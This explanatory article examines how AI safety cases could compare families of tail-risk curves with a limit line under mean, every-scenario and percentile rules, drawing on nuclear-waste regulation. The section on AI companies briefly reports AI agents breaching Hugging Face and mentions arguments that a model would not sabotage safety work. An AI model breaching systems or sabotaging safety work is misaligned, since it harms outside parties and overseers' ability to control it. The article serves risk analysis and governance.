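# Tail-risk limits for AI safety cases: judging the mean estimate or every scenario

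## What is a tail-risk estimate, and what does a safety case do with it?

Tail risk is the risk of improbable but extremely harmful outcomes, such as a reactor meltdown or the failure of a dam above a city. The name comes from the tail of a probability distribution, the far end where rare, large outcomes lie. A tail-risk estimate gives the probability of harm that large, usually per year, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills at least a thousand people. Many of the methods for making these estimates were developed for nuclear power. Some researchers and companies now want comparable estimates for the most capable AI systems, to use in documents called safety cases.

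### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Until then, assurance in industries such as energy and transport had mostly meant following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail. To make a safety case, the developer has to work out how the system could fail.

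In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds, such as who has access to the system and which safeguards are running. The developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and then a board of directors or a regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator both checks the case and makes the decision. The system counts as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

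A safety case's objective can be a probability. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. The general form of such a claim is that harm above x has a probability of less than p per year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It set no target because the right figure would depend on information it did not yet have.

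The evidence in Buhl and colleagues' illustration consists of expert judgements about which capabilities would be dangerous, test results showing that the system lacks them, a report from outside testers and a forecast of later improvements. None of these is a probability per year, so someone needs a risk model to compare them with the objective of one in ten million. A risk model is a calculation that links causes, safeguards and consequences to probabilities of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that risk modelling is distinct from making a safety case. The writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that makes a credible argument, while a risk modeller tries to trace every important route from hazard to harm and estimate its likelihood. The modeller's results can serve as evidence in the safety case,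 for instance for the claim that the developer has found and estimated all the key hazards. A developer can also rest a safety case on testing or formal verification alone, and then there may be no estimate to compare with a limit.

### Building an exceedance curve

TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, illustrates a risk model's output with a simple system that can have either of two accidents.

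| Outcome | Deaths | Probability per year | Probability per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Accident 2 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last column uses a method from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the source of much of this vocabulary. The method orders the outcomes from least to most severe and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most severe. Both accidents kill at least 10 people, so the probability of at least 10 deaths is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Only the second kills 100, so the probability of at least 100 deaths is 0.001.

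Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives an exceedance curve, which shows, for each level of harm, the probability per year that harm is at least that large. Engineers also call it a complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF), or an FN curve when the harm is deaths. Here the curve's height is 0.011 at 5 deaths, 0.001 at 50 deaths, and zero beyond 100 deaths. With only two accidents, the curve is a staircase. A full risk model has many more outcomes, so its curve looks smooth, and analysts usually draw it on logarithmic axes to keep the rare, large outcomes visible.

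The same table also gives the expected harm, which is harm averaged over all outcomes: 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.2 deaths per year. This is the area under the curve. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted expected harm as a summary of risk because it can be the same for a frequent small accident and a rare enormous one. A system with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 200,000 people also has an expected harm of 0.2 deaths per year. Unlike the curve above, its exceedance curve stays flat at 0.000001 out to 200,000 deaths, and anyone worried about catastrophe needs to see that part of the curve.

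### Why one curve becomes a family

The table treated 0.01 and 0.001 as known, but in practice they are estimates. Kaplan and Garrick observed that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, someone asks how confident the analyst is in it. They had in mind the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which had published the best-known curves of this kind. The review committee's main criticism concerned the uncertainty of those curves.

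They answered by separating two ideas that are both called "probability". For a coin, one is the chance of heads on the next toss, and the other is the share of 10,000 tosses that will come up heads. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly and someone who has just picked up a bent one may both put the chance of heads on the next toss at a half. But the tester will expect the share over 10,000 tosses to be very close to half, while the person with the bent coin will have to spread their belief over a wide range of shares.

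The same split applies to accidents. If a system ran under identical conditions for millions of years, records would show how often each accident happened. Even someone who knew those frequencies exactly could not say which year would bring the next accident. This randomness is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. Since nobody has such records, we are also unsure what the frequencies are and whether the model behind them is right. This is uncertainty of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and evidence can reduce it.

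A single exceedance curve can express only chance variation. When the frequencies are uncertain, each possible set of frequencies has its own curve. To extend the Delft example, suppose the rate of the 100-death accident depends on whether a safeguard works as designed. Experts think there is a 90 percent chance that it does. The rate is 0.0005 per year if it works and 0.0055 if it does not. The rate of the smaller accident stays at 0.01 either way.

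| Probability per year of | Scenario A: safeguard works (weight 0.9) | Scenario B: safeguard fails (weight 0.1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 10 deaths | 0.0105 | 0.0155 | 0.011 |
| at least 100 deaths | 0.0005 | 0.0055 | 0.001 |

A scenario is one complete set of assumptions about the uncertain quantities, and it yields one exceedance curve. There are two scenarios here. In a large analysis, a computer typically draws a value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the curve, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, which produces a thick band of curves.

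The numbers were chosen so that the last column matches the original Delft curve exactly, but the principle is general. Kaplan and Garrick note that the expected frequency at any level of harm equals the probability that a single curve would show there. The average curve therefore gives the correct odds, given everything the experts believe, but it doesn't show the one chance in ten that the large accident is five and a half times as frequent as the average.

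Touzet and colleagues place this step at the top of a scale from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The lower levels are worst cases, plausible upper bounds and single best estimates. The fourth level is one curve that mixes both kinds of uncertainty, and the fifth is a family of curves, whose spread shows how much confidence the average deserves. They want high-stakes decisions about AI to aim for the upper levels. They expect a wide spread because there is little historical data on AI harm, and because developers cannot trace a model's behaviour back to a design in the way an aircraft engineer can.

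Kaplan and Garrick summarise the family with percentile curves. At each level of harm, the analyst is 90 percent confident that the true frequency is no higher than the 90th-percentile curve. The curves of different scenarios can cross, so a percentile curve may coincide with one scenario's curve at 10 deaths and another's at 10,000, and it need not match any single scenario's curve throughout.

The words "mean" and "scenario" can be confusing in this literature. Kaplan and Garrick use "mean of the risk curve" for expected harm, which in the example is the single number 0.2. The mean curve is the whole weighted-average column, with a different height at each level of harm, so a regulator who checks it still sees the tail. Kaplan and Garrick use "scenario" for a row in the table of outcomes, such as a pipe break, while Touzet and colleagues use it for a chain of events that leads from a hazard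 to a harm. "Threat pathway" is a clearer name for such a chain. AI-aided bioterrorism and an AI-aided cyberattack are two threat pathways, and a complete risk model includes both in every scenario. Scenarios differ because it is uncertain how much the AI system would help the attackers.

### The limit line

A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart, showing the highest exceedance probability it allows at each level of harm. The line normally slopes downwards, so that larger harms have to be rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* states that the calculated curve should in principle not exceed this line. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative claim, one in ten million per year for 1,000 deaths, amounts to one point on such a line.

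A hypothetical limit might be 0.02 per year for 10 deaths and 0.002 for 100. The average curve in the table and scenario A are below it at both points. Scenario B meets the limit at 10 deaths but is nearly three times above what it allows at 100. The system therefore complies if the regulator judges the average of the family (the mean rule), but not if the regulator judges each member (the every-scenario rule).

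Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to the limit line itself, because it ignores benefits and alternatives. In their view no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person takes on a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefits are available more safely. But when the risk curves of two designs cross, so that neither is plainly riskier, a regulator can still use a limit line to pass or fail each of them.

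### Safety cases at AI companies in late 2026

AI developers have adopted safety cases faster than the numerical methods that go with them. In a 2024 post, Anthropic sketched three possible arguments that a highly capable model would not sabotage its developer's safety work, and acknowledged that none fully succeeded. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks have since referred to safety cases, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has its own research programme on them.

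OpenAI has taken the most concrete recent steps. In July 2026 its AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On September 28 the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Several senior managers are to review each case, and any of them can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not use of the model by staff or the public.

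By November 18, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before staff can use it and another before release. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, rather than comparing its risk with a probability limit. The reviewers named are internal, a Safety Advisory Group overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders are beginning to gain access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, also from November, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators with deep access to the company's models and systems. They assess and report, but they lack a nuclear regulator's power to decide.

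Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance specialists at the University of York, argue that safety cases for frontier AI depart from established practice in ways that undercut the reason for borrowing it. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case starts with the design, continues until decommissioning, and rests on a systematic search for hazards. Much of the AI work instead justifies a finished model at the point of release, on the ground that tests found nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that surviving its test flights is only one part of the argument. They also object to dividing a system's life into stages with a separate case for each. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the complaint about judging only finished models, because they also cover training, but a case that covers only reinforcement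 learning is open to the second objection. The search for hazards matters most for a numerical limit, because the risk from a threat pathway that nobody has listed is missing from every curve in the family.

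## How do the mean rule and the every-scenario rule differ?

A family of exceedance curves can lie below a limit line in more than one sense. Suppose there are n scenarios, and let Gᵢ(x) be the probability per year of harm of at least x if scenario i is correct. Each Gᵢ is one exceedance curve. Let L(x) be the limit line, and let the weight wᵢ be the probability that scenario i is correct. The weights add up to 1.

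- Under the mean rule, w₁G₁(x) + w₂G₂(x) + … + wₙGₙ(x) ≤ L(x) at every level of harm x.
- Under the every-scenario rule, Gᵢ(x) ≤ L(x) at every x, for every scenario i with a weight above zero.
- Under a 95 percent percentile rule, the scenarios with Gᵢ(x) ≤ L(x) have a combined weight of at least 0.95 at every x.

The percentile rule can be applied to each level of harm separately or to whole curves. Suppose one scenario of weight 0.04 breaks the limit only at 1,000 deaths, and another of weight 0.04 breaks it only at a million. At least 96 percent of the weight complies at every level of harm, so the system passes if the regulator requires 95 percent at each level separately. But only 92 percent belongs to scenarios that comply throughout, so the system fails if the regulator requires 95 percent of whole curves to stay below the line. Analysts usually work level by level. The US Environmental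 Protection Agency's *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments* (1998), a review of the risk model for a nuclear-waste repository, explains that with 100 equally weighted curves, the tenth highest value at each level of harm marks the 90th percentile there. The discussion below uses the level-by-level reading.

Any system that passes the every-scenario rule also passes the mean rule and the percentile rule, because neither a mean nor a percentile can exceed the largest value. A system can pass the mean rule and fail the percentile rule, or the reverse.

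The every-scenario rule also requires less information than the other two, because it needs a list of scenarios but no weights. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) illustrate this in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* with a model of a coastal dike, which fails in a year when waves are strong enough to push the blocks off its face. Wave height and steepness vary by chance. Eight other quantities, including the thickness of the blocks, are uncertain, and the analysts had only a range for each. Across all combinations of values within the ranges, the yearly probability of failure ran from about 0 to 0.043. With ranges alone, the weight of the scenarios in which this probability exceeds 0.02 could be anything from 0 to 1. If the analysts treat every value within a range as equally likely, that weight is too small to show up in 10,000 random draws.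 A regulator with a limit of 0.02 would reject the dike under the every-scenario rule and approve it under a 95 percent rule, but the approval would depend on the choice to spread the weight evenly.

### Why the mean curve is the overall probability

The average of the curves has a meaning that no percentile curve has. The law of total probability holds that if exactly one of several possibilities is true, the probability of an event is the sum, over the possibilities, of the probability of each one times the probability of the event given that one:

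P(harm ≥ x) = w₁G₁(x) + w₂G₂(x) + … + wₙGₙ(x)

The right-hand side is the mean curve, and the left-hand side is the probability that someone who holds these weights should assign to harm of at least x in the coming year. Kaplan and Garrick had noted the same equality. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* relies on it when it prefers the mean to any percentile for a decision-maker who needs a single curve.

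The equality applies to each year separately. Chance variation is independent from year to year, but badly designed safeguards stay badly designed until somebody changes them. Multiplying up the mean curve over a century therefore gives the wrong answer, as the example below will show, and so does treating a first accident as irrelevant to the odds of a second.

### A worked example with three scenarios

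The two-scenario example in the previous section showed how the mean rule and the every-scenario rule differ. Adding a third scenario makes it possible to include the percentile rule in the comparison. All the numbers are invented. Experts think an AI system's safeguards probably work, may work only partly, and have a 1% chance of failing completely.

| | Weight | Probability per year of at least 1,000 deaths | Probability per year of at least 1 million deaths |
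|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| Safeguards partly work | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Limit | | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Mean | | 0.00055 (passes) | 0.00005 (fails) |
| 95th percentile | | 0.0005 (passes) | 0.000005 (passes) |
| Highest scenario | | 0.05 (fails) | 0.005 (fails) |

The mean at 1,000 deaths is 0.90 × 0.00001 + 0.09 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000554, a little over half the limit. At a million deaths, the same calculation gives 0.0000505, about five times the limit for that level. The 95th percentile at each level is the value for partly working safeguards, because the best scenario has 90 percent of the weight and the best two together have 99 percent.

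At a million deaths, the system fails the mean rule even though scenarios with 99 percent of the weight comply. The failing scenario contributes 99 percent of the mean there, and about 90 percent at 1,000 deaths. Because no scenario can contribute less than zero, a scenario of weight w breaks the mean rule on its own if it exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 1/w, which is 100 for a weight of 0.01. If safeguards fail, the risk is 50 times the limit at 1,000 deaths, which keeps the mean within the limit, but 500 times at a million deaths, which pushes the mean above it.

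The verdicts are also sensitive to different changes in the experts' opinions. If the experts raised the weight of failure from 0.01 to 0.02, the system would fail the mean rule at 1,000 deaths as well. It would need a weight below about 0.0019 to pass at a million deaths. The 95th percentile would not move until the weight of failure passed 0.05, and then it would jump 100-fold at 1,000 deaths and 1,000-fold at a million. It also would not move if the 0.005 in the table rose to 0.05, so that every accident that kills 1,000 people also kills a million. The system would still pass the percentile rule, but the mean at a million deaths would be about ten times larger. The every-scenario verdict depends only on severity, so cutting the weight of failure to one in a billion would not change it.

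In the table, failed safeguards account for 0.0005 of the 0.000554 chance that the system causes an accident with at least 1,000 deaths in a year. If such an accident happened in the first year, the probability that the safeguards have failed would rise from 0.01 to about 0.90. With nothing changed, the chance of another one the following year would be about 0.045, some 80 times the original mean. At the outset, the chance of at least one such accident in a hundred years of unchanged operation is about 1.5 percent. Compounding the mean as if each year were independent gives 5.4 percent. That is too high because most of the accidents would happen in the few possible worlds where the safeguards have failed, and the calculation spreads them over many.

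The results also depend on how the analyst classifies the uncertainty. The table assumes that the safeguards either work or do not, permanently. An analyst might instead assume that they hold or fail anew each year, with the same probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, for instance because attackers keep changing their methods. The doubt then becomes chance variation, leaving a single scenario whose curve is the old mean curve. The system now passes all three rules at 1,000 deaths and fails all three at a million, though the odds for the coming year have not changed. Earthquake analysts face the same choice. They can treat future earthquakes as random events across a region, or model particular faults whose positions they do not know. The mean curves are about the same, but the percentile curves are much further apart when the faults are modelled.

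The two rules also gave different results in a real calculation for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the US repository in New Mexico whose model EPA had reviewed in 1998. The limit there allows less than a 1-in-10 chance, over 10,000 years, of a radioactive release above 1 regulatory unit, and less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of one above 10 units. The US Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) reports that the department's 2009 baseline calculation produced 300 curves, one of which exceeded the limit at 1 unit. The department traced this to contaminated brine reaching the surface through a borehole, and found that the release was overestimated because one computer program did not pass its limit on the volume of brine to the next. The repository would have failed the every-scenario rule because of that curve, but EPA judged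 the repository by the mean, and it complied.

The outlier still raised the mean. At a probability of 0.001, the mean curve was at 1.10 units and the 90th-percentile curve was at 1.00, both far below the limit of 10 units. At 1 unit, the single outlying curve had a probability above 0.1, so it alone added more than 0.1 ÷ 300, or about 0.00033, to the mean probability.

### When the mean lies above the 95th percentile

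The mean can exceed a value that 95 percent of the weight lies below if the remaining few percent lie far enough above it. At a million deaths in the example, the mean is ten times the 95th percentile. How wide the uncertainty must be for this to happen depends on the shape of the distribution. The standard choice for an uncertain small probability is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

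Suppose that, for a given level of harm, the natural logarithm of the exceedance probability is normally distributed across scenarios, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median probability is then exp(μ), and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). The 95th percentile is exp(μ + 1.645σ), because 95 percent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The mean probability exceeds the 95th percentile when σ²/2 > 1.645σ, or σ > 3.29.

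| Standard deviation of the logarithm (σ) | 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 69th |
| 2 | 27 | 7.4 | 84th |
| 3.29 | 224 | 224 | 95th |
| 4 | 720 | 2,981 | 98th |

At a σ of 3.29, the 95th percentile is about 50,000 times the 5th. For comparison, *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies earthquake methods to the risk that a power grid's frequency drops too low, and combines its uncertain assumptions into 324 weighted scenarios. The 95th percentile was 19 times the 5th for a drop to 49.5 hertz, 53 times for 49.2 and 238 times for 48.8. The spread grows towards the tail, as one would expect where data are scarce. Even the widest of these distributions, if lognormal, would have a σ of only about 1.7, which puts the mean near the 80th percentile. So with ordinary engineering uncertainty, the 95 percent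 rule is usually stricter than the mean rule, and the order reverses only when experts disagree by factors of many thousands.

The lognormal is an approximation here because it allows values above 1, which a probability cannot take. With a median of one in a billion and a σ of 3.29, capping the values at 1 lowers the mean by about 0.1%. With a median of one in a million, it lowers the mean by more than 10%, so σ must be somewhat larger than 3.29 for the mean to exceed the 95th percentile.

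At a σ of 3.29, half of the mean comes from the worst one in 2,000 scenarios, those above the 99.95th percentile. Experts know least about these scenarios, and a computer drawing scenarios at random is most likely to miss them. Missing them is a problem for every rule, especially the every-scenario rule.

### How many scenarios count as every scenario?

An analyst can check every scenario when there are three, but dozens of uncertain quantities produce too many combinations to list. Analysts then usually draw a sample, in which each scenario's probability of being drawn equals its weight, and apply the every-scenario rule only to the scenarios in the sample.

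In the example, each draw misses the scenario of failed safeguards with probability 0.99, so n independent draws all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. A developer who draws 50 scenarios would therefore report a pass under the every-scenario rule with probability 0.61, and one who draws 300 would report a pass with probability 0.05, for the same system and the same beliefs. Adding draws to a sample can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, because it never lowers the highest curve.

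A regulator can fix the sample size by asking how many draws it takes to be reasonably sure of reaching the worst 1 percent. The chance that every one of n draws falls below the 99th percentile is again 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one lies above it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Setting this to at least 0.95 gives

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

and the smallest whole number that satisfies it is 299. This is the sampling condition in EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006), the US rule for the New Mexico repository. EPA's 1998 review gave the answer as 298, which yields a probability of 0.94996 and so falls short by a hair. The department had drawn 300, and nothing turned on it.

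The same formula gives 59 draws for the 95th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th. Drawing a scenario of weight w at least once, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 3/w draws, so a scenario the experts consider a one-in-a-million chance takes about three million.

If more than 1 percent of the weight broke the limit at some level of harm, 299 independent draws would all comply at that level less than 5 percent of the time. A regulator who sees 299 compliant curves can therefore be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of the weight complies at that level. When an analyst applies the every-scenario rule to a random sample, the rule becomes a percentile rule with a confidence level attached, and its strictness depends on the number of draws.

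The formula assumes independent draws, but large risk models often sample differently. For the New Mexico repository, the department used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each uncertain quantity into 100 equally probable slices and takes one value from each. Every set of 100 scenarios therefore includes values from both ends of each range. EPA accepted the formula anyway because it judged that this method covers the ranges better than independent draws do. That is true of each range separately, but the method does not ensure that several quantities reach their worst values in the same scenario.

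The dike model shows how much such combinations can matter. Helton and colleagues first drew 10,000 scenarios at random, with even weights, and the highest yearly probability of failure among them was about 0.018. They then added 256 scenarios, one for each way of setting all eight uncertain quantities to the top or bottom of their ranges, and the highest value rose to 0.043. Although 10,000 draws is far more than 299, they understated the worst case by a factor of more than two. With a limit of 0.02, the dike would have passed the every-scenario rule on the random sample but failed it with the 256 scenarios included.

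Sampling affects the mean rule as well. A sample of 50 that misses the failed safeguards puts the mean at a million deaths near 0.0000005, and the system passes when it should fail. At 1,000 deaths, a single draw of failed safeguards among 50 can make the system fail when it should pass, because that draw gets a weight of 0.02. But the mean has a fixed true value, and the estimate approaches it as the sample grows. Hansen, Brooks and colleagues tested this in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, for a proposed US repository in Nevada with 392 uncertain inputs. They repeated the analysis with three separate samples of 300, and the mean, the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimated radiation dose were similar each time. They did not compare the highest curves.

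Analysts can also measure the remaining error in the mean and allow for it. The rule for the New Mexico repository requires 95 percent confidence that the true mean complies, and the department estimates this confidence from the differences among the means of three separate sets of 100 curves. In the 2009 calculation with the outlier, the confidence range at a probability of 0.001 was 0.37 to 1.77 units, around a mean of 1.10. In the previous calculation, it was 0.48 to 0.92 units, around a mean of 0.72.

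Importance sampling also reduces the error in the mean. The analyst draws many scenarios from the dangerous region and then reduces their weights so that the average stays correct. The every-scenario rule uses no weights, so the same technique only makes a bad scenario more likely to turn up. A regulator who wants this rule to give two careful developers the same verdict has to specify, besides the limit line, either the list of scenarios that count or the ranges of the uncertain quantities and the way to search them.

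## How have regulators of nuclear and other hazards chosen?

US nuclear regulators have chosen between these rules several times, mostly settling on the mean. The closest precedent for an AI limit is the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the New Mexico repository where one outlying curve exceeded the limit in 2009. For this single site, regulators set limits on exceedance probabilities, required a family of curves and wrote into law how to compare the curves with the limits.

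### A limit that runs for 10,000 years

The repository is 655 metres underground, in a layer of salt that will slowly close around its contents. It holds waste from making nuclear weapons, mostly rags, tools, protective gear and sludge contaminated with plutonium and similar long-lived elements. The Department of Energy runs it and must show that it is safe, and EPA judges whether it has. According to EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1997), Congress required EPA to finish general standards for burying highly radioactive waste, write criteria for applying them to this site, and rule on the department's application, in that order. EPA completed the standards in 1993, issued the criteria in 1996 and certified the repository in May 1998. The first waste arrived ten months later.

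Under 40 CFR 191.13, part of the general standards, the chance of releasing more than one unit over 10,000 years must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of releasing more than ten must be below 1 in 1,000. To count units, analysts divide the predicted release of each radioactive substance by its allowance and add up the fractions, so a total of 1 is one unit. EPA's 1998 review gives the plutonium allowance as 100 curies for every million curies of long-lived transuranic waste in the repository, so one unit of plutonium is one ten-thousandth of the transuranic radioactivity buried there. Spread evenly over 10,000 years, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is one in ten million per year, the figure Buhl and colleagues used in their AI illustration. But a unit measures released radioactivity, and a release of ten units need not kill anyone.

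Chance variation in the department's risk model comes from future drillers who bore through the repository while looking for oil or gas. For each scenario, a computer simulates 10,000 possible futures, each a random sequence of boreholes with its own dates, places and consequences, so an assessment with 300 scenarios contains three million futures. The height of the curve at x is the share of futures in which more than x units escape. In the first application, uncertainty of knowledge covered 57 physical quantities, such as the permeability of the shafts.

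EPA settled some of the largest uncertainties by rule, so they never entered the family. In its proposal, EPA (1995) called it "fruitless" to predict human technology and behaviour over 10,000 years, and told the department to assume that present conditions continue. In its final criteria, EPA (1996) assumed that people will keep drilling at the surrounding region's average rate over the past 100 years, and will not stop when they hit waste. It also assumed a 1 percent chance each century that miners will remove all the known minerals within the site. This can happen only once, and is about 63 percent likely over 10,000 years.

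These assumptions are artificial, but both the mean rule and the every-scenario rule need something like them. Nobody could list the societies that might live above the repository in the year 9000, let alone say how probable each is. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide which facts about future attackers and defences a developer may vary and which it must take as given.

### Why EPA chose the mean

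40 CFR 194.34 sets the criteria for judging the results. The department must give each uncertain quantity a documented probability distribution, draw values at random from its full range, and generate enough curves to be fairly sure that at least one falls in the worst 1 percent. It must also show EPA every curve. Only the last requirement compares the results with the limits, and it requires the department to demonstrate, with at least 95 percent confidence, that the mean of the curves complies.

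In its 1995 proposal, EPA explained that it also wanted the other curves so it could see under which conditions the repository might fail and count how many curves broke the limits. EPA would consider that count in its judgement but would not be bound by it.

Before choosing the mean, EPA compared it with the median and with higher and lower percentiles. It preferred the mean because every curve influences it, from the best case to the worst, and nobody can know which curve describes the real repository. The law of total probability provides a stricter argument for the same rule.

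EPA rejected the median and all lower percentiles as too weak to protect public health. The median barely responds to the curves with large releases, including those that break the limits, so 49 percent of the scenarios could exceed a limit by any factor and the median would still comply. EPA thought that any specific higher percentile would be extremely difficult to justify. A regulator who proposes a 95 percent rule for AI would have to explain why 95 is better than 90 or 99.

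EPA chose 95 percent for its confidence requirement because that figure is commonly accepted in statistics. This choice matters less, because it concerns only the error from using a finite sample. The department can reduce that error by running more simulations, but doing so does not change which scenarios lie above the 95th percentile. With only three batches of curves to compare, the department has to allow a margin of 2.9 standard errors instead of the usual 1.6.

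Compliance by every curve was not among the options EPA examined. The agency did ask for comments on two other ideas.

One option was to require that both the mean and the median comply. EPA kept the mean alone for total releases, but it adopted the double test for the same site's limits on radiation doses to individuals and on groundwater contamination. EPA (1998), a report on the statistics of that test, requires 95 percent confidence for the median as well as for the mean. Adding the median can change the result only if it is higher than the mean, which happens when a minority of scenarios lie far below the rest. With uncertain small probabilities, a few scenarios usually lie far above the rest instead, so adding the median to a limit on catastrophes would seldom change the result.

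The other idea was to fold all the uncertainty into a single curve. That curve is the mean curve, so the department would be following the mean rule without being able to show the spread. EPA noticed a version of this problem, remarking that with one curve it is hard to see which quantities are responsible for its shape. It also saw an advantage in not having to choose between mean, median and percentile, although using the single curve amounts to choosing the mean.

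Meeting the limits is necessary but not sufficient. The standard is a "reasonable expectation" of compliance. EPA said that, besides the statistical estimate, it would consider whether the modelled events were reasonable, how the department had used expert opinion, and whether the peer review was adequate.

### What commenters objected to

A federal appeals court upheld the criteria in full in June 1997, after New Mexico challenged parts of them. Many of the objections that EPA answered concerned what went into the curves. The criteria allowed the department to claim that warning markers and records would keep some future drillers away. Many commenters doubted that markers would work for 10,000 years or even a fraction of that time, though others believed that distant civilisations would understand them. EPA had no rigorous way to measure how well markers and records would work, so in 1996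 it limited any credit for them to several hundred years, and about 700 at most. It also ruled that the department could never assume that markers prevent all drilling, even for a short period.

EPA examined the records behind roughly 1,600 input values in the department's application and at first questioned 58 of them. After receiving more documentation, it still had concerns about 24. It ordered the department to rerun the whole assessment with values or ranges that EPA had chosen.

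The plugs that drillers leave in old boreholes show how this worked. If plugs stay sealed, gas from the decaying waste builds up, and a later borehole may release it with some of the waste. The department had assumed that in 98 percent of boreholes the plugs would mostly fail after two hundred years, letting the gas escape. In its certification decision, EPA (1998) was not satisfied with the evidence for this and extended the permeability range for decayed plugs down to that of intact concrete, a thousand times lower. Commenters worried about errors in both directions. Under the mean rule, EPA could respond to such a dispute by widening the range, without finding out who was right. Under an every-scenario rule, the dispute would have been about where to put the end of the range, because that would have mattered most.

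Some members of the public complained that EPA had mostly varied one input at a time when looking for the important ones, and so could have missed harmful combinations. EPA replied that varying groups of inputs hides which one is responsible. It also said that in the part of the model that simulates gas and brine, the effects of all 33 inputs it had classed as unimportant added up to a change of 47 percent, while each important input changed the results by 101 to 103,611 percent. Adding up separate effects does not rule out interactions, as the dike model showed. The rerun is better evidence because it changed the disputed inputs together.

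Another objection was that EPA's sensitivity tests had never varied the conceptual models, the basic accounts of how the site works. EPA acknowledged this but relied on its own review and on a panel of outside experts. The panel accepted every conceptual model except the one for solid waste pushed out by gas pressure, and it judged the values from that model reasonable anyway. The 300 curves therefore represent uncertainty about the inputs far more fully than uncertainty about the models.

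### How close the repository came to its limits

The Department of Energy has repeated the assessment for each of EPA's five-yearly reviews. The table shows the mean curve at the two probabilities in the rule, with figures from the department's 2014 application.

| Calculation | EPA decision | Mean release at probability 0.1 (limit: 1 unit) | Mean release at probability 0.001 (limit: 10 units) | Upper confidence bound at 0.001 |
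|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun ordered by EPA | 1998 | 0.124 | 0.382 | 0.436 |
| Baseline for the 2004 application | 2006 | 0.088 | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Baseline for the 2009 application | 2010 | 0.090 | 1.100 | 1.770 |
| 2014 application | 2017 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 0.384 |

The mean release was never more than an eighth of what the rule allows, and even the highest confidence bound, 1.77 units against a limit of 10, left a margin of more than a factor of five. The margin in probability is much larger. At a release of 1 unit, the mean probability in the rerun was below 0.0001, against a limit of 0.1. Because the curves fall steeply there, releases ten times larger than estimated would have used up the whole margin, while the probabilities would have to be about a thousand times higher than estimated to do the same. A developer who reports only the margin in probability could make a thin margin look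 comfortable.

In the original 1996 application, all 300 curves complied. EPA's review puts the highest of them at a probability of 0.0002 for a release of 1 unit, 500 times below the limit, so the repository would also have easily passed the every-scenario rule. The two rules gave different results for the 2009 baseline, where an overestimate in the software caused the outlier. This record shows that a regulator can run the mean rule for decades and that the results are stable enough to check. It is little evidence of how regulators would behave if the mean complied narrowly but a tenth of the curves did not, and no error explained why.

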